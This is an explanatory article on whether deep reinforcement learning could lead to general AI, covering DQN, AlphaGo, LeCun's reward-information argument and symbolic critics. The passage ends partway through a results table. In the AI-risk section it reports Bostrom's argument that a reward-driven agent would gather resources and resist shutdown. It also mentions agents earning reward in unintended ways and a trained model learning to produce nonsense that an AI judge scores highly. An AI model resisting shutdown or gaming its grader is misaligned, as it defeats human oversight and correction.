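# Doubts about deep reinforcement learning as a path to general AI, 2016–2019, and how they fared

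## Why deep reinforcement learning looked like the route to general AI

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. Deep RL became prominent after 2013, when the London company DeepMind used it to play Atari video games with the screen image as input. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, and an estimated 200 million people watched.

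Many researchers at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and at OpenAI, a laboratory that opened in December 2015, expected deep RL to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Others thought this unlikely, including some deep RL researchers. The dispute was most active between 2016 and 2019. It did not end when large language models took over the field, because developers now use RL to train those models too.

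### A small game, step by step

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick broken. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) asked readers to imagine learning this game without knowing what a ball or a wall is, using only the pixels, the control and the score.

That is an RL problem. The program that plays is the *agent*, the picture on the screen is its *observation*, and a push of the joystick is an *action*. The *reward* is the change in the score since the last step. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in deep RL it is usually a neural network.

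The agent's aim is to maximise the reward still to come, which RL researchers call the *return*. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the rewards from the present step $t$ to the end of the game, and shrink each one according to how far off it is:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the return, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the game ends at step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

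The difference between reward and return matters even in Breakout. DeepMind's agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from the back. Breaking a brick in the tunnel earns no more points at the time than breaking its neighbours, but it leads to more points later, and the agent has to learn this from the score alone.

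Breakout is easy in one respect, because it gives points often. If it gave points only for clearing the whole wall, researchers would call the reward *sparse*, and an agent moving at random might never earn any. A designer could then substitute a *shaped* reward, which also gives points for steps towards the goal, such as keeping the ball in play. In either case the agent has to *explore*, meaning try actions whose value it does not yet know, because it would never find the tunnel if it always chose the action it currently rated highest.

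### Two ways to learn a policy

One family of methods learns values. The agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays well from then on. With good estimates the policy is trivial: take the action with the highest number. The standard method, Q-learning, rests on an identity called the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \,\right]$$

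The asterisk marks the true value under the best possible play, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 5. The agent moves left, breaks a brick for 1 point, and reaches a situation where the network values the best action at 4.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $1 + 0.99 \times 4.8 \approx 5.75$. This estimate is slightly better informed than the original 5 because it includes a reward the agent actually received, so the training step moves the network's estimate slightly towards it. This kind of Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning the agent never builds a model that predicts how the game will respond.

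Training can become unstable because the network learns from targets computed from its own estimates, and earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often failed this way. Mnih and colleagues addressed the problem with *experience replay*. Their agent stored its most recent million steps and trained on random batches of 32, which broke up runs of similar frames. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely without replay. To explore, the agent chose every action at random at first, and one in ten after the first million frames.

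The other family, policy gradients, adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. David Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from 2016 by one of the leaders of the AlphaGo project, gives the rule as

$$\frac{\partial L(u)}{\partial u} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s,u)}{\partial u}\; Q^{\pi}(s,a) \,\right]$$

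where $u$ stands for the network's weights, $L(u)$ for the expected return, $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}$ for the return that follows under the current policy. Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer at DeepMind, described the simplest version in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*: after a win, raise the probability of every move that led to it, and after a loss, lower the probability of every move. A brilliant move in a lost game goes down with the rest, and only the average over a great many games puts that right.

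Policy gradients suit robots because the force on a joint can be any amount within a range, so a program can't compare the value of every option as it can with a joystick's handful of positions. Many systems use both methods, with one network choosing actions and another estimating their value.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Most of the evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from two test beds. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 games. The agent sees a 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and the software uses the game score as its reward.

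Bellemare and colleagues set out to measure generality. They wanted games varied enough to support a claim of general competence, interesting enough to represent real problems, and written by people with no stake in the experiment. They also proposed tuning a method on a few games and then testing it on others, and used five games for tuning and 50 more for testing. An agent still learned each test game from scratch, so only the method and its settings had to carry over. Their own learning programs beat trivial strategies, such as holding one button down throughout, in 40 of the 55 games, but no single method did well on all of them.

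The second test bed is a set of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, ranked it second in popularity to Atari. The agent usually observes the position and velocity of each joint. In the task called Reacher, a two-part arm must bring its tip to a target, and the reward depends on the distance between them. HalfCheetah is a two-legged body that can move only forwards or backwards, and its reward is its speed. Shaped rewards like these are easy to write because the simulator tracks where everything is.

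Atari scores are not comparable from game to game, so researchers convert them to a *human-normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random play's score}}$$

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%. If random play earns 2 points, the human 30 and the agent 16, the agent scores 50%. In DeepMind's results, the human was a professional games tester. DeepMind's 2015 agent ranged from 2,539% on Video Pinball to 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. A single result like Video Pinball can raise the average a lot, so many later papers give the median score across games instead. The score also doesn't measure how much practice the agent had. A method's *sample efficiency* describes how little experience it needs to reach a given performance.

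### The results that persuaded people

The 2013 agent, which Mnih and colleagues called a Deep Q-Network (DQN), played seven Atari games. It beat all previous methods on six and a human expert on three. Two years later DeepMind published a larger trial in *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN outperformed earlier methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49.

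People were impressed less by the scores than by DeepMind's use of the same network design, algorithm and settings for every game, including boxing, car racing and shooting. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the learning method was general, but the agent that mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. In a June 2016 blog post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as his tutorial, Silver (2016) claimed human-level performance in almost all of the Atari games and said that a single network had learned several of them.

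Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search, and even professionals find it hard to explain why one position is better than another. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) described a system that narrowed the search with two networks. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million moves from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by RL, playing against versions of itself. A value network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a tree search tried out possible continuations, using the policy network to propose moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, when experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away. It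 beat Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later.

AlphaGo began by imitating people, but its successor AlphaZero learned without doing so. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and a network with random weights. At each move, a tree search guided by the network produced a better move than the network's initial output. Training then adjusted the network to bring its output closer to the search's result, and its prediction of the game's outcome closer to the actual outcome (–1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The improved network guided the next search, and the cycle repeated.

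AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), in under two. That speed depended on 5,000 of Google's custom chips generating games in parallel. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained version lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 60 games to 40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could search using the exact rules of each game, a perfect model of its world that neither DQN nor a robot in a kitchen has. DeepMind also trained a separate copy for each game, as it had before. Even so, the same method had beaten decades of specialised engineering in three games without using human examples.

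### What the laboratories said

Silver (2015), in an earlier set of slides titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put "AI = RL" in a heading. The 2016 tutorial had "RL + DL = general intelligence", where DL is deep learning, and gave the aim as "a single agent which can solve any human-level task". The reasoning was that RL can express nearly any task as a number to maximise, and deep learning can find what matters in raw input without an engineer specifying it, so the two together could in principle handle any task.

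In a 2016 lecture at the University of Oxford, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the company's mission was first to solve intelligence, then to use it "to solve everything else". He and Silver hoped that AlphaGo's methods would one day help with climate modelling and disease analysis. But after the match in Seoul, Google wrote that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range and flexibility of human intellect.

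OpenAI bet on giving agents a large supply of tasks. In April 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit that put Atari games, simulated robots and simpler problems behind one programming interface. In December it released Universe, which let an agent operate a computer as a person does, by viewing the screen's pixels and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Universe offered a thousand environments, from Flash games to web pages. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) set the goal of one agent that would use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar tasks quickly, "a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be "general-purpose algorithms" that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem. Jack Clark (2016), who then worked at OpenAI, concluded in *Issue 19* of his newsletter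 that the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Shunyu Yao, a later OpenAI researcher, described the plan in retrospect as turning the digital world into an environment and solving it with reinforcement learning.

In the Universe announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged how far there was to go. It classed every existing system, including AlphaGo, as "Narrow AI", and observed that agents started each task from nothing and acted at random through tens of millions of trials. Only 100 of the thousand Flash games in the release came with a reward function, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. On some browser tasks, RL failed to reach the reward, and OpenAI got results by having the agent copy human demonstrations.

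### Why it mattered for AI risk

Many writers on AI risk expected that if AGI came out of RL, it would be a single agent that planned and acted to achieve a goal derived from its reward function. Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. A small mistake in the reward would then become more dangerous as the agent grew more capable. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general ability to arrive as a widening range of services, each with a bounded task, as AI automated more of the work of developing new ones. He argued that this would not require a single agent with long-range aims, though he did not claim that dangerous agents were impossible. He also argued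 that a network trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward, since reward is a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. Much therefore depends on whether training on long, open-ended tasks instils lasting goals anyway, and on whether people would choose to build unified agents even if good services were available.

### The doubters' evidence

Critics of deep RL as a route to AGI drew on very different kinds of evidence. Some argued from principle that a reward carries too little information to teach a mind very much, or that deep RL's networks lack the symbols and rules that reasoning needs. Such arguments, if sound, apply to future systems as well as present ones. Practitioners reported what went wrong when they used the methods, and collected cases in which an agent earned its reward in a way nobody had intended. One of these practitioners, Irpan, still called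 deep RL "one of the closest things that looks anything like AGI".

Other researchers ran controlled experiments, which can establish a good deal about a particular algorithm but less about its successors. They repeated training runs with only the *random seed* changed, the number that determines a run's chance events. They compared deep RL with much simpler search methods on the same simulated robots, and they altered games after training to see whether the agents could still play them well. Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DQN had scored 0%, became a test case. Researchers also compared deep RL agents with people learning the same games. There were public arguments over OpenAI's and DeepMind's later showpieces: the video-game players AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

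## The argument that reward carries too little information

The best-known objection in principle came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook. In December 2016, at the machine-learning conference NIPS, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "car" or "plane". LeCun used "unsupervised learning", which he also called "predictive learning", to mean training a network to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest.

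The sizes of the layers stood for amounts of information. In *A Path to AI*, a slide deck from January 2017, LeCun estimated how much a machine has to predict in each trial. In RL it predicts only the reward, a single number that comes once in a while, which he put at a few bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In supervised learning it predicts a category or a few numbers, which he put at 10 to 10,000 bits. A machine that predicts the next frames of a video must predict millions of bits. The figure of 10 matches an example LeCun used in a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, where picking one label out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or just under 10 bits.

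He attached a warning to the millions of bits: "But these are unreliable bits!" Other slides in the deck suggest he meant that much of what the network has to predict is chance, because many futures can follow the same stretch of video and the camera records only one of them. A network that only minimises its error will predict the average of the plausible futures, which looks like a blur.

LeCun also quoted a calculation that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had posted on Reddit in 2014. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds. If experience has to set the strength of every synapse, the brain needs about $10^{14}/10^9 = 10^5$ pieces of information per second, and Hinton thought only the senses could supply that much. One bit of reward per second over a lifetime would provide a hundred-thousandth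 of a bit per synapse.

Another slide was headed "Not a jab at RL". LeCun's own laboratory did RL, and had just won a competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom. He complained that model-free RL works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". In the 2022 interview he compared a learner driver, who needs about 20 hours of practice, with an RL system that has no model of the world and must drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learns not to. That complaint depends on how hard each trial is to run, as well as on how much information it provides. AlphaZero could play on thousands of chips at once, but nobody can run trials with real cars that way.

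LeCun was content to let reward set an agent's goals, but he objected to it as the main source of the agent's knowledge. The agent in his slides has an objective, and it plans by trying out actions in a learned simulation of the world before it takes them.

In February 2019, at a conference on computer chips in San Francisco, LeCun revised his cake analogy, replacing "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" learning. The new term makes it clearer that the labels come from the data itself. Language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT were already learning this way, by predicting missing or following words. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes his forecast that the next revolution in AI "will not be supervised or purely reinforced". He admitted that the method did not yet work well on video.

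### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument is that a learner can't take in more information than its feedback contains. General intelligence requires a great deal of information about how the world works, but reward supplies very little per trial, and trials outside a simulator are slow and expensive. So most of what a general system knows must come from another signal, and only the stream of observations contains enough information.

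The mathematical limit on how much a learner can take in applies to all its feedback, and an RL agent gets observations as well as rewards. Even in Q-learning, the target for each update includes the estimated value of the next state, which depends on what the agent observed there. Still, model-free training only encourages the network to learn what bears on reward, so a DQN agent isn't trained to learn more about walls than helps it score.

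It is much less clear how much information intelligence needs. Hinton's calculation assumes that experience has to set every synapse, but evolution may have set a good deal in advance. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that DNA holds far too little information to specify each synapse. Evolution probably supplies a learning procedure and some useful wiring, in which case the senses need to supply less information than Hinton's division suggests, though still a lot.

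The argument's weakest point is that it treats all bits alike. A video of television static contains an enormous number of bits per frame but nothing to learn. Reward provides few bits, but all of them concern what the designer wants. If AlphaGo's policy network had been trained only on prediction, it would have kept imitating human players, including their blunders. It learned which moves to prefer from wins and losses. AlphaZero was given only the result of each game, which carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, and it became stronger than any human. But its network also learned from its own tree search, which provided much more information per game than the result alone.

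*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the amount of information in a training signal from its usefulness. The researchers froze a language model's 7.6 billion weights and trained only a small set of added parameters. With 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised the model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

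They attribute the gap to the kind of information each method provides. A worked solution contains many bits, but nothing in it marks which features matter and which are accidents of wording, so the network has to store both. In their RL runs, the network produces four answers to each problem and gets at most one bit about each. Over many samples, whatever the right answers have in common builds up, while the accidents cancel out. RL therefore provides less information, but it separates the useful part from the rest.

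This result counts against ranking methods by bits alone, but it doesn't show that reward could have built the model. Thirteen numbers can't hold a knowledge of arithmetic and English, so they must have changed how the model used abilities it already had from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have met similar problems in pretraining. In another of their comparisons, the unmodified model scored 88% on the same word problems, so some of the 15-point gain may come from the test set-up. The set-up is less likely to explain the gain on harder problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, where training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 30% to 54.5%.

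### A cake with many cherries

DeepMind's researchers answered LeCun with their own picture, a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can have many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and, according to Synced, supported its point with a method called hindsight experience replay.

If a robot arm is meant to push a puck to a marked spot but leaves it 20 centimetres to the left, a sparse reward gives zero and the agent learns almost nothing. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt again as if the place where the puck stopped had been the goal, which turns the failure into a success at a different task. After enough attempts stored this way, the agent can push a puck to many places, including the marked one. The method only works for tasks where a program can swap one goal for another and calculate the new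 reward.

*Auxiliary tasks* follow a similar idea. In 2016 DeepMind built an agent called UNREAL that played for score but also practised changing what appeared on the screen and predicting whether a reward was about to arrive. These extra tasks train the same network that chooses the actions, so it can learn something useful during long stretches without points.

Both methods address the complaint that reward is rare. But they also support much of LeCun's argument, because the extra information comes largely from the observations, such as where the puck ended up or how the pixels changed, rather than from the reward.

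In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave a bolder reply in "Reward Is Enough". They proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would be sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. In one of their examples, the single, simple goal of staying fed requires a squirrel to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and allow for the seasons.

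As a research programme, this is nearly the opposite of LeCun's view, but the thesis concerns which abilities an agent would eventually acquire, while LeCun was asking how much experience it would take. Silver and his co-authors did not guarantee sample efficiency. The thesis also allows an agent to learn to predict its surroundings as a means to more reward, which is close to what LeCun recommended. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether to begin with an agent acting in a rich world or with a network predicting recorded data, which is where the developers of language models began.

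### The same count for language models

The comparison is much more exact for language models, because one network goes through both kinds of training. In pretraining, it predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its error is measured at every token. In the RL that developers use for mathematics and programming, the network writes a whole answer before a program marks it right or wrong.

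How much can a model learn from the mark? If a fraction $p$ of its answers are right, the average information in one verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information in a pass-or-fail reward is highest, at 1 bit, when the model's probability of success, $p$, is 0.5. It falls to about 0.47 bit at $p = 0.1$ and to only 0.08 bit at $p = 0.01$, where the model nearly always fails and learns little from another failure.

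In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared these amounts with the information a model gets from pretraining. He estimated that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token answer, which he took as typical of early reasoning models, provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. That is 30,000 times less than in most of pretraining, or about 370,000 times less if only 1% of answers are right. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, Ord put the ratio at around a million.

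On the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Patel used the same formula to show why RL can't come first. An untrained model might have to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. In pretraining, it sees the answer, "blue", which gives it nearly 17 bits of information. In RL, it learns only whether its guess was right, which gives it about 0.0002 bits on average, and it would need about 100,000 guesses to find the right word. Pretraining makes correct guesses common enough for this feedback to be informative.

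Developers have arrived at much the same rule in practice. In *Lecture 5* of his online course on training language models, Nathan Lambert lists seven projects that select in advance the problems the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. In that range, a verdict carries at least 0.7 bit of information.

Experimental evidence also supports the count. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes training small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights. One RL run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer it delivered at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, which should have been ample, and it learned as well as full training. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons lacked the capacity to learn everything full training could, which is also consistent with the count. DeepSeek-R1-Zero,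 a Chinese model whose makers applied RL directly to a pretrained network, went through 5.3 million answers, which provided at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

Karpathy added a related complaint. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a problem and reaches the right answer in three. RL then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns, just as it does with every move of a won game. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because one bit at the end is used to judge every step. A person who solves a problem, by contrast, reviews the solution and sorts the good steps from the bad.

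The obvious remedy is to reward each step, but Karpathy explained that steps are hard to grade. A program can check a final answer against the answer key, but a person or another model has to judge an unfinished argument. If the judge is a language model, the model being trained will learn to produce nonsense that the judge gives full marks. One newer approach trains a specialist model for each subject and has the specialists score a student model's output token by token, so the dense signal again comes from other models' predictions. Lambert reports that Xiaomi did this with a model in December 2025 and that the student matched its best teacher in each field.

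Karpathy still regards RL as an improvement on pure imitation, since it can find solutions that no person has written down. But he called the years of RL on games a "misstep" that OpenAI shared, and he included his own work on Universe. Agents that pressed keys at random met rewards too rarely to learn, he said, and people now train computer-using agents successfully because they start from a language model. This is effectively the order LeCun proposed, and Karpathy favors it after trying the reverse.

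Ord noted that the numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit from either kind of training. Much of the information in the internet's text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is also hardly worth learning. He suspects that because reward carries so little information, RL makes a model excellent at the tasks developers chose but does little for the rest. DeepMind's Atari agents fit that pattern, since training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. For language models this remains a hypothesis, and Morris and colleagues cite work in which RL carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than supervised fine-tuning did.

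### The cherry's share of the bill

RL may take a large share of the computing even if it supplies a small share of the information. Ord collected the available evidence in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). RL for the first reasoning models probably used about 1% as much computing as pretraining. OpenAI used ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, which would raise the figure to 10% if o1's was 1%. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computing for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that level but had not reached it. These figures are mostly guesses, since laboratories seldom publish them.

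He also tried to estimate how much spending on RL improves performance. In OpenAI's charts for o1, scores on a mathematics contest rose from about 33% to 66% as RL computing grew a hundredfold. Letting the finished model think a hundred times longer raised them from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, RL computing would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking time. Large increases in RL were affordable while it was 1% of the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

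Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), because the figure rests on slopes read from a few points in one company's charts. The choice of algorithm also matters, since in a smaller study one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as another on comparable tests. Epoch AI adds that some tasks became possible only after more RL, however long the earlier models had to think. Ord's slope may therefore describe OpenAI's early methods better than RL in general, but the underlying bit count doesn't depend on those charts.

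### What LeCun got right, and what he still disputes

Lambert compares LeCun's cake to how developers now build language models. Pretraining on internet text is the bulk of the cake, supervised training on instructions is the icing, and RL is the cherry, though he adds that for agents RL may be "more than just the cherry in compute". LeCun was right about the order of the stages, and also about their proportions if they are measured by how much information each stage provides.

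LeCun was less accurate about which kind of prediction would succeed. His 2017 slides were mostly about video, and they called generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another, "extremely promising". Text prediction succeeded instead, even though text is a poor source of information by his own measure. A token yields about 3 bits, fewer than an image label, while a video clip yields millions. But text was easier to predict because, as LeCun explained in 2022, a network can give a probability to every word in a list of 100,000, whereas nobody knew how to do the same for every possible continuation of a video.

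Despite the success with text, LeCun advised researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) to abandon both RL and generative models. Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning* reports his clarification that he meant researchers working on common sense and reasoning, and that people interested in applications could keep using generative models. He proposes a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable detail, which would deal with the "unreliable bits" on his old slide. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still did not expect large language models to lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he had also said it was unclear whether any kind of self-supervised learning would reach human-level intelligence or only that of a cat.

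## Critics from the symbolic tradition

LeCun wanted machines to learn mainly by prediction and only a little from reward. Other critics thought neither would be enough if the learner was an ordinary neural network. They drew on *symbolic AI*, an older approach in which a program holds its knowledge as symbols and rules. A symbolic program for Breakout might have a symbol for each brick and a rule that a ball destroys any brick it hits. They thought general intelligence needs explicit objects, relations, rules and causes, and that training a network on reward produces only a mapping from pixels to joystick movements. Such a mapping can fail when the pixels change in ways that wouldn't trouble a person.

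The best known of these critics was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who published two papers on the subject in January 2018.

### A network that couldn't copy odd numbers

In the first paper, *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus returned to an experiment he had run in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers. The numbers were in binary, so a network represented 7 by switching on its units for 4, 2 and 1. After training, the networks copied some new even numbers correctly but got every odd number wrong, turning 15 into 14, for example.

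Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the unit for the last digit had never been on during training. Both "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and make that one 0" fit the training examples perfectly. A programmer who writes $f(x) = x$ avoids the problem because $x$ is a variable that can stand for any number. Adding more units or layers to the network made no difference. Marcus concluded that networks can *interpolate*, or handle new cases that lie among their training examples, but can't *extrapolate* to cases outside them.

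These networks were tiny, and nothing in their training data favoured copying over the other rule. The experiment is good evidence that a learner needs some bias towards the right kind of rule before it can generalise as people do. Most of the later dispute is about a question the experiment doesn't settle, which is whether a programmer has to build that bias in or a network could learn it from much broader training.

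Marcus thought deep RL had the same weakness. According to a popular video about DeepMind's Atari agent, after 240 minutes of training the agent "realizes" that a tunnel is the best way to beat Breakout. Marcus replied that the agent had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in a narrow set of situations. His start-up, Geometric Intelligence, had seen agents fail in a similar way on a slalom game, though he gave no figures.

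Gary Marcus also criticized deep learning more broadly, arguing that the networks of 2018 had no way to learn from a definition. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have one. He also argued that a network could learn that taller children know more words without representing the reason, which is that children grow while they are learning to talk. With Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, Marcus had collected questions that need common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning. Marcus and Davis's book for general readers, *Rebooting AI* (2019), urged engineers to start from basic knowledge of time, space and causality.

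Marcus proposed keeping deep learning for perception and joining it to symbolic programs for inference, a combination now usually called *neurosymbolic AI*. He thought LeCun's predictive learning was useful but insufficient, because the resulting networks would still need enormous amounts of data and lack explicit variables.

### A hybrid that learned from reward

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan at Imperial College London had already built a small hybrid of this kind, described in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They kept reward as the training signal but changed the form of the learner's observations.

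In their game, the agent is a plus sign that moves among circles and crosses. The agent loses a point for touching a circle and gains one for touching a cross. A small neural network, trained on 5,000 unlabelled images, picks out the shapes on the screen and sorts them into types. The program then tracks each object from frame to frame, on the assumption that objects persist and don't jump far. Finally, it records the positions of nearby objects relative to the agent, such as a cross two steps above it.

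The agent learns values by Q-learning, but with a separate table $Q^{ij}$ for each pair of object types $i$ and $j$. To choose a move, it adds up the values from every table that applies at that moment:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i,j} Q^{ij}(s^{ij}, a)$$

Here $s^{ij}$ is the relative position of the two objects. Because the table uses only types and relative positions, whatever the agent learns about one cross applies to all crosses, wherever they are.

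Garnelo and colleagues compared this agent with DQN by the share of collected objects that were crosses, where chance is about 50%. When the objects always started in the same grid, DQN found a diagonal path that collected only crosses and reached 100%, while the hybrid reached about 70%. When the objects started in random places, the hybrid still reached about 70%, but DQN stayed around 50% throughout training. The same happened when both agents trained on the grid and were then tested on random layouts.

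DQN scored perfectly on the grid by learning a route that was useless once the objects moved. Its failure on random layouts is weaker evidence against it, because training lasted only 100,000 steps. By comparison, DeepMind's first Atari agent gradually reduced its random exploration over its first million frames. Garnelo and colleagues conceded that DQN might learn the random game with more training, but predicted that it would never do so by training on the grid alone. They also accepted that neural networks could one day do the symbolic half of the work.

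### Breakout with a changed layout

The critics' most cited experiment came from Vicarious, an AI company in California. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a program on ordinary Breakout, changed the layout, and tested it without further training. (This Silver is Tom Silver, not AlphaGo's David Silver.)

A Schema Network doesn't learn a policy. It learns how the game works, and then plans. Its knowledge consists of *schemas*, small rules of cause and effect such as "if the ball is next to a brick of this colour, a reward follows". In simplified form, the program predicts the next moment like this:

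$$\phi_k = \mathrm{AND}(\text{conditions of schema } k), \qquad \alpha' = \mathrm{OR}(\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots, \phi_n, \Lambda)$$

A schema $\phi_k$ is active when all its conditions hold, which may include an action by the player. The variable $\alpha'$ is a fact about the next moment, such as the ball being at a certain position. It is true if any schema predicts it, or if $\Lambda$ holds, meaning the object was already there and no schema moves it. The program learns by adding one schema at a time, and keeps only schemas that make no false predictions on the recorded frames. Each schema is a template that applies to any suitable object in any position.

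The OR keeps each possible cause of an event separate, so the program can reason backwards. It picks the earliest reward that looks reachable, finds a schema that would produce it, finds what would meet that schema's conditions, and continues back to something the player can do now.

The main comparison was with A3C, DeepMind's model-free successor to DQN. For the first four tests below, A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout and the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. For the last test, both trained on 200,000 frames of a game with randomly arranged bricks, in which hitting bricks of some colours gained a point and hitting others lost one.

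| Change after training | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall across the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
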